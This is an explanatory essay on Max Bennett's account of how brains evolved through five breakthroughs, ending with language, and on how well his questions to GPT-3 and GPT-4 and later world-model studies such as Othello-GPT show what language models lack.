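# Max Bennett on language, shared simulation and large language models

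## Language as a way to share what we imagine

Max Bennett is an entrepreneur who has co-founded several AI companies and taught himself neuroscience while running them. In his book *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), he tries to explain the human brain by tracing the order in which its parts and abilities evolved and matching each new ability with a method that AI researchers use.

The book sorts this history into five steps, which Bennett calls breakthroughs: steering, reinforcing, simulating, mentalizing and speaking. In his account, language lets people share what they imagine, so knowledge can grow over generations. He also draws on this history to assess large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn first by predicting the next piece of a text, so they start from speaking, the fifth breakthrough, and Bennett thinks they lack simulating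 and mentalizing. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on whether he is right about people and apes.

### Five breakthroughs

The first brains, in worm-like animals around 600 million years ago, did little more than steer. Bennett explains in *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future* that these animals could find food just by continuing forward while its smell grew stronger and turning at random when the smell faded. The first vertebrates, about 500 million years ago, added reinforcement learning, repeating whatever had led to a reward. In this way, a fish can learn to escape a maze and remember the route a year later.

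Early mammals gained a new brain region, the neocortex, about 150 million years ago, and with it the ability Bennett calls simulating. An inner simulation is a state of the world that an animal imagines but does not currently perceive, such as a remembered event or an action it might take. A rat in a maze can imagine several paths before it moves. Bennett discussed the evidence in the Inner Cosmos podcast episode *How did human brains get runaway intelligence?* (2024), and added that the rat's brain releases a little dopamine when the rat imagines the path that leads to food, so it trains itself on an event that has not happened.

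Primates then began to model their own minds and those of others, which Bennett calls mentalizing. His favourite illustration comes from Emil Menzel, who in the 1970s showed a chimpanzee named Belle where he had hidden food. Another chimpanzee, Rock, kept stealing it, so Belle waited until Rock looked away. Rock then started pretending to look away, and Belle responded by leading him to the wrong place and doubling back to the food.

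On another podcast, Brain Inspired's *BI 181 Max Bennett* (2023), he described most of the steps in the series as each giving brains a new source to learn from. A fish learns from what it does. A rat also learns from what it imagines doing. An ape can also learn from what another ape does, if it works out what the other is trying to achieve. Copying the movements alone tends to fail, as engineers found when they trained self-driving cars to imitate human drivers. The drivers never drifted off the road, so the cars never saw how to get back onto it. A human can also learn from what another human has only imagined. Steering is not part of this scheme, though even a nematode learns to avoid salt if an experimenter starves it in salty water.

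Bennett calls all this a first approximation and mentions some evidence against it. One experiment, which nobody had repeated when he spoke, found that a fish could learn without reward, which is hard to explain if fish have no model of the world. He also recalled that an attempt to repeat a study of monkeys planning for future thirst had produced weaker results. In his lecture slides, Bennett (2024) grades the evidence for each ability from strong to preliminary and still controversial.

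### The snake and the hunt

Bennett's argument about language rests mostly on two examples. In one, a hunter finds that the red snake is good to eat and the green one is dangerous. That evening, this knowledge exists only in the hunter's memory, as an inner simulation. Rats would each have to meet a snake to learn the same thing, while chimpanzees might learn by watching another chimpanzee deal with one. A human can tell others which snake to avoid, and they can add this to their own picture of the world without seeing a snake.

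The other example is about planning a hunt. A hunter imagines one person going left while another goes right and drives the animals towards the first, and sees that the plan would work. Once the hunter describes it, four or five people share the plan and can act on it together. The hunter does the trial and error mentally, and the whole group can use the result. Speaking to Lux Capital, an investment firm with its own podcast, Bennett said that animals had inner simulations for more than 100 million years before any of them could share one directly.

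Language lets people share what they imagine only approximately. When a speaker mentions a green snake, each listener has to imagine their own. Bennett accepts this and describes language as a heavy compression of what passes between two minds. Listeners must infer what the speaker means, which is why he thinks mentalizing had to come before language. After a conversation, each person has a separate simulation, usually similar enough to the others for a task such as a hunt.

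### Labels and grammar

Bennett identifies two features that distinguish language from other kinds of communication. One is the declarative label, a symbol that brings a thing or an action to mind. A dog that has learned "sit" knows that it may get a treat if it sits when it hears the sound. Linguists call that an imperative label. A person who hears "sit" in a story thinks of sitting without having to sit down. The snake example needs declarative labels because the listeners don't have to do anything about the snake that night.

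The other feature is grammar, which lets speakers change meaning by ordering and combining labels. "Max jumped over Charlie" and "Charlie jumped over Max" use the same labels to describe different events. Without grammar, a speaker would need a new signal for every event and could hardly describe one that had never happened.

Bennett does not insist that only humans have language. He told Lux Capital that it is an open question whether whale song counts as a language, and that his claim concerns when language appeared in our own line of descent. According to OpenAI's *Understanding Animals* (2026), the linguist Gašper Beguš has shown that sperm whales produce sound patterns analogous to human ones. But structure in the sound does not show that the clicks refer to absent things, such as a squid that is out of range, and they would have to do something like that to challenge Bennett's account.

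### The same brain areas, different instincts

Bennett rejects the textbook explanation for why children learn to talk and chimpanzees don't, which is that two regions of the neocortex, Broca's area and Wernicke's area, are language organs. Damage to Broca's area can leave a patient unable to produce language, and damage to Wernicke's area can leave a patient speaking fluently but not making sense. But in a part of the book that Ian Leslie republished as *The One Weird Trick That Gave Humans Language*, Bennett writes that chimpanzees, bonobos and macaques have both areas, with nearly the same connections as in humans, and that damaging them doesn't change a monkey's calls.

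Bennett thinks ape calls come from a separate, older system in the amygdala and brainstem that ties sounds and gestures to emotional states. Humans still have this system and use it to laugh and cry. He describes a teacher in his fifties whose brainstem lesion had cut the neocortex off from the muscles on one side of his face. The man could smile with only half his face when asked to, but he smiled with his whole face when the doctor told a joke.

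Bennett suggests that language arose from a change in instinct, rather than from a new brain region or a reworking of ape calls. He compares it with flight. Birds hatch with urges to jump, flap and glide, and use a general ability to learn to work out how to fly. Children likewise have inborn urges that lead them to language, and Bennett calls this set of urges the language curriculum.

Bennett's argument from anatomy is weaker than it looks. His best evidence that the classic language areas are not special is that children who lose the entire left hemisphere still learn to talk, using the right one. But the right hemisphere is also human, so we cannot learn from these children whether a chimpanzee's neocortex could support language. Bennett's slides also list a projection from motor cortex to the larynx as unique to humans, though he denies that it unlocked language. Arnon, Carmel and Fisher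 (2025) treat language as a set of facets with separate evolutionary histories, including vocal learning, linguistic structure and its social underpinnings. On that view, the instincts Bennett describes might explain only the social facet.

### The language curriculum

The curriculum for language starts well before the first word. By four months, babies take turns with their parents in exchanging sounds, facial expressions and gestures. They vocalize, then watch and wait for a reply, and they match the length of their mothers' pauses. Bennett says that chimpanzee infants don't do this.

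By nine months, infants engage in joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same object and each checks that the other is doing so too. Following a gaze is much simpler, and even turtles do it. Researchers have tried hard to rule out the possibility that the baby just wants the toy. An infant who points at something keeps pointing if the parent only looks at the infant and speaks with enthusiasm, or only looks at the object. The infant stops once the parent looks back and forth between the two, and is often content without getting the object.

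Children learn labels through joint attention. When a child and a mother are both looking at a cup, and the child has checked that they are, both have a cup in mind. If the mother then says "cup", the child has good reason to attach the sound to that object rather than to the table or the mother's mood. One-year-olds who engage in more joint attention have larger vocabularies a year later. Once children have learned labels, they begin combining them into sentences.

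Bennett is more tentative about why humans ask questions. He suspects that they have an inborn urge to ask about other people's simulations and to report their own, which would also explain the pleasure they take in stories. Children ask "Hungry?" or "Want this?" before they can build a sentence. Kanzi, a bonobo famous for his grasp of human symbols, asked for food and play but, according to Bennett, never asked about anyone else's mind. Anyone who can share information can also lie, and Bennett cites Robin Dunbar's theory that gossip keeps language worthwhile by exposing liars to punishment.

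Joint attention correlates with vocabulary but may not cause it to grow, since attentive parents may give a child both more joint attention and more words. Joint attention also cannot be the only way to learn words, because language models learn to use them from text alone. This is consistent with Bennett's claim, which is about how a child learns words in a couple of years from very little data.

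Bennett also draws support from AI, but this evidence is weak. In the 1990s the linguist Jeffrey Elman trained neural networks to predict the next word of a sentence. In Bennett's telling, they failed when Elman showed them sentences of every complexity at once, and succeeded when he began with very simple ones and made them harder in stages. Bennett takes this as proof of how much a curriculum matters. But Rohde and Plaut (1999) ran similar simulations and found that the networks did not need to start with simple sentences. Simplified input held them back as the artificial languages became more like English. Even if Elman's result had stood, it concerned the order of sentences in a training set, not an infant's urge to check where its mother is looking, so the analogy does not strengthen the infant studies.

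### What apes do with an ignorant partner

Bennett's most categorical claim is that apes do not engage in joint attention and show no interest in whether others see what they see. In *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins object to the kind of comparison behind such claims. Researchers typically compare Western children, raised among adults who point at things and name them, with captive apes who have had little of this, and test the two groups with different procedures. This design cannot show whether a gap between them comes from species or upbringing. The objection matters a good deal for Bennett's argument, which depends on the missing instincts being inborn.

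More recently, Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos who had spent plenty of time with humans and already knew how to point. Kanzi was one of them. One person hid food under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. A second person, the partner, sat behind a barrier that had a window in some trials and not in others. The barrier was then removed, and the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it. Each bonobo did 24 trials in which the partner had seen the food being hidden and 24 in which he had not.

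The odds that a bonobo pointed were about three and a half times as high when its partner was ignorant, and it pointed sooner. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect.

Two published replies dispute whether the bonobos represented their partner's ignorance. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, notes that the familiarization trials had taught the bonobos that a partner who sees the hiding will hand over the food anyway, so they may just have learned when pointing was unnecessary. Without a point, an ignorant partner would find the right cup only a third of the time. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, ask the reader to imagine being chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. You would bang on the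 window and point for any passing stranger, without knowing what the stranger knew. They say that to show that bonobos represent ignorance, researchers would need to show that the animals expect something specific of an ignorant person, such as that he will look for information.

Even if the bonobos did understand that their partner was ignorant, Bennett's argument is largely unaffected, because he already credits apes with mentalizing. Townrow and Krupenye themselves say that the pointing was imperative, meaning that the bonobos pointed to get food. The experiment did not test whether bonobos point the way an infant points at a dog, just to have someone look at it with them.

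I find an older observation that Townrow and Krupenye cite more troublesome for him.

 

Crockford and her colleagues found that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a nearby snake when their groupmates did not know about it than when they did. Townrow and Krupenye caution that arousal or the groupmates' own behaviour could explain the difference. If neither does, ape calls are less automatic than Bennett describes, and some apes do have an urge to inform others, though they still have no way to report a snake that is no longer there.

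### How ideas pile up

Bennett argues that language lets people pass on what they have worked out, so the next generation can start from there. Somebody makes a bone needle, somebody else improves it, and nobody has to invent sewing again. Ideas that help people survive spread further, so the ideas themselves begin to evolve. Bennett calls the resulting explosion of complexity the singularity that already happened. Researchers call the process cumulative culture, and he says the theory is not his. Harvard Magazine (2023) describes a similar theory from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that human brilliance comes more from sharing information in communities across generations than from clever individuals.

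Morgan and colleagues (2015) used stone tools to test how much of this needs language. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* describes their experiment, in which learners tried to learn to make simple Oldowan tools under five conditions. Some worked alone, by reverse engineering, and some had a model to emulate but no teaching. The rest had a tutor who used basic visual teaching, gestures, or gestures and speech together. Each condition had six to eight transmissions from tutor to apprentice. Skill passed on better with each step up the series, but gestures and speech together did not do significantly better than gestures alone.

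With samples that small, researchers could easily miss a real benefit of speech. Gesture is also compatible with Bennett's theory, since a sign can be a declarative label just as a word can. Teaching someone to strike a stone happens with the stone in hand, so it hardly requires the ability Bennett cares about, which is describing what is absent. And all the learners were modern humans who had grown up with language and knew what a lesson was, so even the results from the silent conditions are little guide to how ancestors who had no language learned.

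The other half of the argument is that chimpanzees can only watch each other, which soon limits what they can learn from one another. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested that limit in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They gave two groups at a Zambian sanctuary, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that released food if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. About 75 balls lay close by at all times. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, though each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts.

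The researchers then trained one female in each group and ran 39 two-hour sessions with her as the demonstrator. Fourteen others learned the trick, each after watching it succeed at least nine times. The number of successes they had seen accounted for who learned and when far better than learning alone did. However, a chimpanzee named Renate saw 406 successes and never got the food.

This counts against the view that apes only reinvent what they could have found by themselves. Bennett never held that view, and he includes imitation in his fourth breakthrough. The study doesn't show accumulation, because humans supplied the invention and no chimpanzee improved on it. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* comes closer to showing it. Its chimpanzees had mastered a laborious way of getting a food token out of a puzzle box, and then saw another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small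 minority switched while the old method still worked. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of those who had watched switched, and later the majority combined elements of what they had learned. So habit, as well as the lack of words, may limit how far apes build on each other's inventions.

Improvement across generations does not always require language, or even copying. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention an experiment in which homing pigeons flew more efficient routes over several "generations", as newcomers replaced experienced birds. This meets a common definition of cumulative culture. But a flight route is much simpler than a bone needle, and Bennett could fairly say that he is writing about culture without an obvious limit, for which humans are still the only clear case.

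The order of events is harder for Bennett's account, in which language arrives and culture then takes off. *The origins of language in teaching* proposes nearly the reverse, that our ancestors already had richer traditions of tool use and foraging than living apes have, and that language first evolved to cope with those traditions. If so, some culture accumulated before language, and each then helped the other develop.

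## Bennett's questions to GPT-3 and GPT-4

Bennett came to neuroscience because his work kept running into Moravec's paradox, as he told Samuel Arbesman in the Lux Capital interview *Exploring the History of Intelligence*. Computers easily do sums that people find hard, yet engineers struggle to build a machine that can wash the dishes. The five breakthroughs suggested an explanation. In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, Bennett wrote that AI already had steering, reinforcement learning and language, but had skipped simulating and mentalizing, which evolved after reinforcement learning and before language.

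Bennett concedes that "skipped" is a little strong. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, tries out possible moves before choosing one, and this is a kind of simulating. But a board game has fixed rules, and the players can see the whole position. A squirrel jumping between trees has endless ways to place its paws, only rough information about the branches, and needs that keep changing. Bennett claims that no AI system could plan reliably in conditions like those.

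In *Looking for Rosie*, an otherwise glowing review of the book, William Bernstein (2024) rejects the idea that AI has to follow the brain. Aircraft don't fly the way birds do, so he expects successful AI to look nothing like brain tissue. Bennett could accept much of this. He told Arbesman that birds seem to have evolved simulation independently of mammals, in a brain structure that looks quite unlike the neocortex. If evolution produced simulation twice, engineers might find another way to do it. A language model could therefore lack anything like a neocortex and still be able to simulate. We have to test what it can do, as Bennett tried to with a handful of questions.

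### Predicting the next word

Bennett first questioned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *What the evolution of our own brains can tell us*, an extract from the book, he describes how it learned. After each guess at the next word, the training procedure slightly adjusted the weights, or connection strengths, in the network to bring its output closer to the right answer. After an enormous number of these adjustments, GPT-3 could continue sentences it had never seen.

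Bennett thinks that the language areas of the brain do something similar. Most people finish "Roses are red, violets are" without effort. Memory alone could explain that, so he also leaves the last word off one of his own sentences, and the reader fills in "do" despite never having seen the sentence. These examples show that people can predict words, but they are not much evidence that people learn or produce language that way.

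Bennett thinks people, unlike GPT-3, can also check an answer against an inner simulation. A child learns "two" and "three" as labels for fingers or stones that a teacher is also looking at, and "add" as a label for something one does with them. Adding one finger to three always gives what the teacher called four. This works with imagined fingers too, because they behave like real ones. According to Bennett, GPT-3 can complete "1 + 1 =" because it has seen that sequence a billion times. People often answer the same way, but they can also picture one thing next to another and see why the answer is right.

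### Four unfinished sentences

In June 2022 Bennett gave GPT-3 the openings of four sentences that he thought a person could finish only by simulating something.

| The sentence | GPT-3's ending | What a person works out |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 1 = 3, so x equals... | 1 | Taking 1 from both sides leaves 3x = 2, so x is 2/3 |
| The narrator looks toward the sky from a windowless basement and sees... | A light, which the narrator knows is a star and is happy about | In the imagined room, the ceiling is in the way |
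| Someone throws a baseball 100 feet above the narrator, who jumps and... | Catches it and has a lot of fun | The ball is far out of reach |
| A driver going from New York to Los Angeles is an hour past Chicago and finally... | Gets to see the Pacific Ocean | On a mental map, most of the country still lies ahead |

Bennett concluded that GPT-3 did not understand even simple aspects of how the world works. Researchers already knew that language models struggled with such questions, and he did not present this as a discovery. He was struck that a model trained on so much of the internet, at a cost of millions of dollars, could fail questions that a middle-school pupil would answer correctly.

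The algebra answer is wrong however we read it, but the other three are harder to judge because GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a lot of text is fiction. Someone who writes about looking toward the sky from a windowless basement may well be describing a dream, and GPT-3's ending would suit a children's story. Bennett could have tested GPT-3 more fairly by asking directly whether a person can catch a ball 100 feet overhead.

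Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different endings, and Bennett gives one ending for each opening. A better test would use many questions and several attempts at each. Even then, a wrong answer can result from the wording of the question, and different wording might have produced the right one.

### Questions that people also get wrong

Bennett's best evidence that people have both a word predictor and an inner simulation comes from the cognitive reflection test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick devised to see whether people can resist an answer that comes to mind immediately. In its most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, because if its price is x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. Most people say ten cents, but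 then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Another question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. The tempting wrong answer is 100 minutes.

In December 2022, GPT-3 answered ten cents and 100 minutes. Bennett takes this to mean that GPT-3 has only the automatic system, while people can stop and simulate. But "ten cents" doesn't look much like a habitual word prediction. People probably get it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, a real calculation that answers an easier question. GPT-3 may have got it from the many articles that mention the common mistake.

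Simulating can also mislead people. Bennett gives the example of Tom W., who is meek, wears glasses and likes soft music. Most people say he is more likely to be a librarian than a construction worker. Bennett supposes that there are 100 construction workers for every librarian, and that 95% of librarians are meek but only 5% of construction workers are. For every 100 librarians, 95 of them meek, there would then be 10,000 construction workers, 500 of them meek. A meek person from these two groups would have only a 16% chance of being a librarian (95 out of 595).

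The result depends on his guess about how many people work in each job. If there were fewer than 19 construction workers per librarian, "librarian" would be the better answer. But the mistake he describes is real, because most people never think about the numbers and instead picture a librarian and a construction worker and ask which one Tom resembles.

Bennett thinks that an inner simulation corrects the thoughtless answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but with Tom W., the simulation produces the thoughtless answer and counting corrects it. Bennett could reply that counting imagined people is a simulation too, just as he describes algebra as a simulation of shifting values. But if simulating includes all of that, it covers almost any careful thinking, and it is hard to say what solving a problem without it would look like.

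### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience supports Bennett better than the puzzles do. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) review the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand sentences, yet can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly when someone reads or hears a sentence respond little when the person does sums or solves a logic problem.

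So people can think without their language areas, as Bennett's account requires. But the evidence does not show that the rest of the brain renders a simulation when it solves a problem. Logic and arithmetic also use a network that is active in many demanding tasks, while reasoning about other people's beliefs uses a different one, so dividing the brain into a word predictor and a simulator is probably too simple.

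Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2024) applied this research to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using the language to do things in the world). They found that models had become very good at formal competence, but their functional competence remained patchy and often needed extra training or help from other software to improve. GPT-3's sentence about the star fits the distinction well, since its grammar is perfect. Fedorenko worked on both papers, so their conclusions are not independent.

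Evolution gave people separate brain areas for language and reasoning, but an artificial network that learns from text could come to do both with the same connections. If it did, we would expect its answers to improve without anyone adding a separate simulator.

### GPT-4 gets them right

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a few months before Bennett's book. According to Bernstein's summary of the last chapter, programmers trained the new model to break the bat-and-ball problem into its algebraic parts, but other failures kept appearing. OpenAI left the details of GPT-4's data and training method out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so readers can't use the report to check this account. GPT-4 might have improved because OpenAI trained it on this type of puzzle, or because it had become better at reasoning in general.

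By July 2024 Bennett was more impressed. He told Inner Cosmos that he would have expected language models to fail on common-sense questions such as the one about the baseball, and that they did until GPT-4, which answers them "really well". He said the same of questions about what other people know or believe. AI now seemed to him to be taking almost the opposite path from the brain, starting with language, the last of the five breakthroughs, and working backwards, because text contains so much information about the world and people.

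Bennett still did not think that GPT-4 was simulating. He said that it solves these problems in a completely different way from people, and that the difference matters because a model that does well on one task may fail on another. The four sentences no longer support this view, though it may be right. In the book, he uses GPT-3's wrong answers as evidence that it has no inner simulation. If right answers aren't evidence that GPT-4 has one, the questions can only provide evidence that a model lacks one.

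Bennett gave Arbesman a more practical view. He agreed that language models lack mentalizing and a grounded model of the world, but said that making them bigger might get round the problem for many uses, because a model can read millions of examples of how people behave, far more than a child can learn from in a few years. He wanted developers to keep the difference in mind mainly to predict where a model was likely to fail.

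Others had already been arguing about whether bigger models would stop making such mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander expected each new GPT to avoid the blunders that critics had found in the last one. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted this in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, because he thought that huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. Alexander's prediction held for Bennett's questions. But Pinker also argued that even if the blunders went away, this would not show that human language works like a GPT, a view close to Bennett's later position.

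GPT-4 also did better on other tests of common sense. A team at Microsoft Research asked models how to stack a book, some eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces an earlier model's answer, which was to balance the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail, then put the laptop and the book on top. The team presented GPT-4's answer as showing more common sense.

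But xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could easily be led into saying outrageous things about everyday objects, for example when asked about eating soup without a spoon. The post suggests that models have trouble learning the most basic facts about tools from text because people rarely write them down. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport looked at problems that GPT-4 failed in the Microsoft tests and argued that they all required it to simulate the future. His diagnosis is very close to Bennett's and is based on harder problems.

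### Had the models seen the answers?

GPT-4 might have got Bennett's questions right because the answers were in its training data. The bat-and-ball problem was famous long before GPT-3. The first version of GPT-4 could not have learned the four sentences from Bennett's book, which came out after the model. Later versions might have, since the extract puts the sentences, the mistakes and the corrections together on a public web page. Bennett told Inner Cosmos that nobody outside the companies knows what is in the training data, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has worked out an answer or repeated one from that data.

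An exam gave cleaner evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On overexcitable children* that ChatGPT got a D on a midterm set by the economist Bryan Caplan, who then bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Its training data ended before the exam became public, so it can't have memorized the exam, though an economics exam tests different things from a question about a basement.

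Other attempts to rule out memorization went worse for the models. A writer for Scientific American tried ChatGPT on a puzzle about missiles and suspected ChatGPT had not really learned how to solve it. The writer changed the missiles to boats and altered the numbers, and ChatGPT got it wrong again. This test has the same weakness as Bennett's, since it used only one puzzle in one conversation.

Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) did this more systematically in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*. They wrote problems with the same traps as the bat-and-ball and widget questions but different stories and numbers, and gave them to successive OpenAI models. The smallest models often failed to understand the problems. As the models grew, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, as people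 do. The ChatGPT models, including GPT-4, mostly gave the right one.

On this evidence, Bennett tested GPT-3 at a stage when its wrong answer of ten cents was a sign of progress, since a model has to follow the question fairly well to make that mistake. Because the new problems were unfamiliar, the later models probably had not memorized the answers. They could still have learned a general method for this kind of puzzle, which would help them much less with a different kind.

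Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who studies common sense in AI, gave a simpler explanation for such successes in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. She said the models reflect the intelligence people have shared online, and we underestimate how much of it there is because no person could read it all. This fits Bennett's idea that text is rich enough for a model to work down from language. It also means a question that is new to the person asking it can be very similar to thousands in the model's training data.

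### Working in steps

The later models could also write out their working. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces. If its answer to the bat-and-ball question has to start with the price, it must solve the whole problem before writing anything. If it first writes that the ball costs x and the bat costs x + 1.00, that text becomes part of the input for predicting the next words. It can then write 2x = 0.10 and reach five cents, with each step easy given the one before. Antikythera's *Generality* compares this to *Portia* spiders, which solve problems that seem too hard for such a small animal by working slowly, in many tiny steps.

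*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from about 18% to 79%. The model had not changed, so when GPT-3 immediately gave Bennett a wrong answer, that did not show it was unable to produce the right one.

The ChatGPT models' immediate answers had also improved. When Hagendorff and his colleagues stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, the models still avoided most of the traps, so written steps do not explain all of the improvement.

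Companies then began to train models specifically to reason. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Roughly, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Models of this type learn to try different approaches, notice mistakes and go back. Current ones prove theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove, so we can no longer learn what they lack by asking them to solve 3x + 1 = 3.

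In Bennett's terms, this training combines the fifth breakthrough, language, with the second, reinforcement learning. The result looks much like the third, simulation, because a reasoning model that considers several solutions before giving one resembles his rat in the maze. But the model writes sentences instead of imagining places, and those sentences may not fully record how it reached its answer. Writing things out also works best for problems that people can put into words, and it is too slow for some tasks, such as a squirrel's adjustments in the middle of a jump.

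## Whether training on text produces a world model

Bennett believes that GPT-4 uses a different process from a person to answer the baseball question. If he is right, the difference should show in new situations. In 2024 he said on Inner Cosmos that he thought language models could not keep learning after training and had no model of the world that they could use to form and test hypotheses.

Bennett told Lux Capital, for example, that if ChatGPT is trained on the claim that the Earth is flat, it will believe it, so people have to keep falsehoods out of the training data by hand. A good scientist who hears the same claim runs experiments and rejects it.

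The flat-Earth example is weaker than it seems. The web contains plenty of flat-Earth articles, and chatbots still answer that the Earth is round. The full body of text on the subject includes far more writers who treat the Earth as round, and a model trained on it can also learn what sort of writer disagrees. Bennett's worry makes more sense where most of the text is wrong, because training on more of it would not help.

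He expressed much the same view on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2025. According to the programme's summary, ChatGPT must have some kind of model to work, but it lacks the kind of world model brains have because it can't run experiments and update its beliefs based on the results.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers use "world model" to mean several different things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define it modestly, as a set of possible states and a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In the board game Othello, x is the list of moves so far and φ(x) is the board that results. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a system that has learned the world model should then treat them alike.

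Engineers who build agents usually want the definition to include actions too. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) defines a world model as a function f(s, a) that takes the present state s and an action a and gives the next state. Including actions matters because a system that has only watched may confuse what predicts an event with what causes it. For example, when people carry umbrellas, it will probably rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't bring rain.

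Bennett also requires that a system be able to compare its model with the world and correct it. A system could therefore have a world model by Vafa's definition but not by Bennett's, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference. It helps to ask separately whether a system represents the world, whether it can test a guess while working on a task, and whether it retains the result afterwards.

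### Representing what the text describes

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* contrasts a language model, which can only predict the next word in a description of a fire, with a world model, which can simulate the heat, the loss of oxygen and the collapse of the building. People who think text is enough argue that these aren't alternatives, because a model that didn't keep track of the fire would often get the next word wrong.

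Andreas's *Language Models as World Models* uses an old example about two people buying presents for Jack. Janet offers to buy him a top, and Penny tells her not to, because he has one. Penny's next sentence begins "He will". A sensible ending, such as one in which he makes Janet take it back, depends on who owns what and what people do with presents they don't need. There are far too many such stories for a model to memorize an ending for each. A model that tracks the situation can handle stories it has never seen, so training to predict the next word should favour such a model.

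Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a GPT-type network, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Othello has too many possible games to memorize. Each move can also flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. Othello-GPT still learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and the probe got nearly every square right. When they altered that activity to change a disc on the internal board, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match.

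Bennett accepts similar evidence about rats. In The Cognitive Revolution's *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett*, he describes how the neuroscientist David Redish recorded place cells, neurons that each fire when a rat is at a particular spot in a maze. When the rat pauses at a fork, the cells for places further along the possible paths start firing. If reading a rat's place cells counts as evidence of an inner simulation, then reading a board from Othello-GPT should also count as some evidence. But the rat evidence goes further, because the cells fire for places the rat has not yet reached, while the probe finds only the present board.

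Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and that the features they learned were similar across models. *Does AI Understand the World* takes Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that language models work out what the world is like, but leaves the question of real understanding to philosophy, which has no agreed test for it.

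A probe can mislead, however, by finding information that the network never uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that findings about the insides of language models often fail to generalize and that researchers draw causal conclusions their evidence can't support. Li's team partly met this objection by altering the network's activity as well as reading it. But they showed only that the network used the board to choose legal moves, not whether it would use the board for anything else.

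Vafa and colleagues designed a test for that. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it then gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello games scored 0.70, while one without that earlier training scored 0.71. Four other types of network scored higher with the earlier training than without it, but none scored above 0.69.

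The researchers also found a likely reason, which is that the network had learned enough of the board to do what its training rewarded. When they trained it to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves.

### From Kepler's orbits to Newton's law

Their better-known experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses, but he could not explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton explained it with a law that also applies to much else. To test whether a transformer would resemble Kepler or Newton, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planetary motion and trained one to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

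Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already used this law should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers gave the transformer the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points.

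They then trained it on forces from many more solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got five different formulas from five different samples of solar systems. All five were nonsense, and three left out distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

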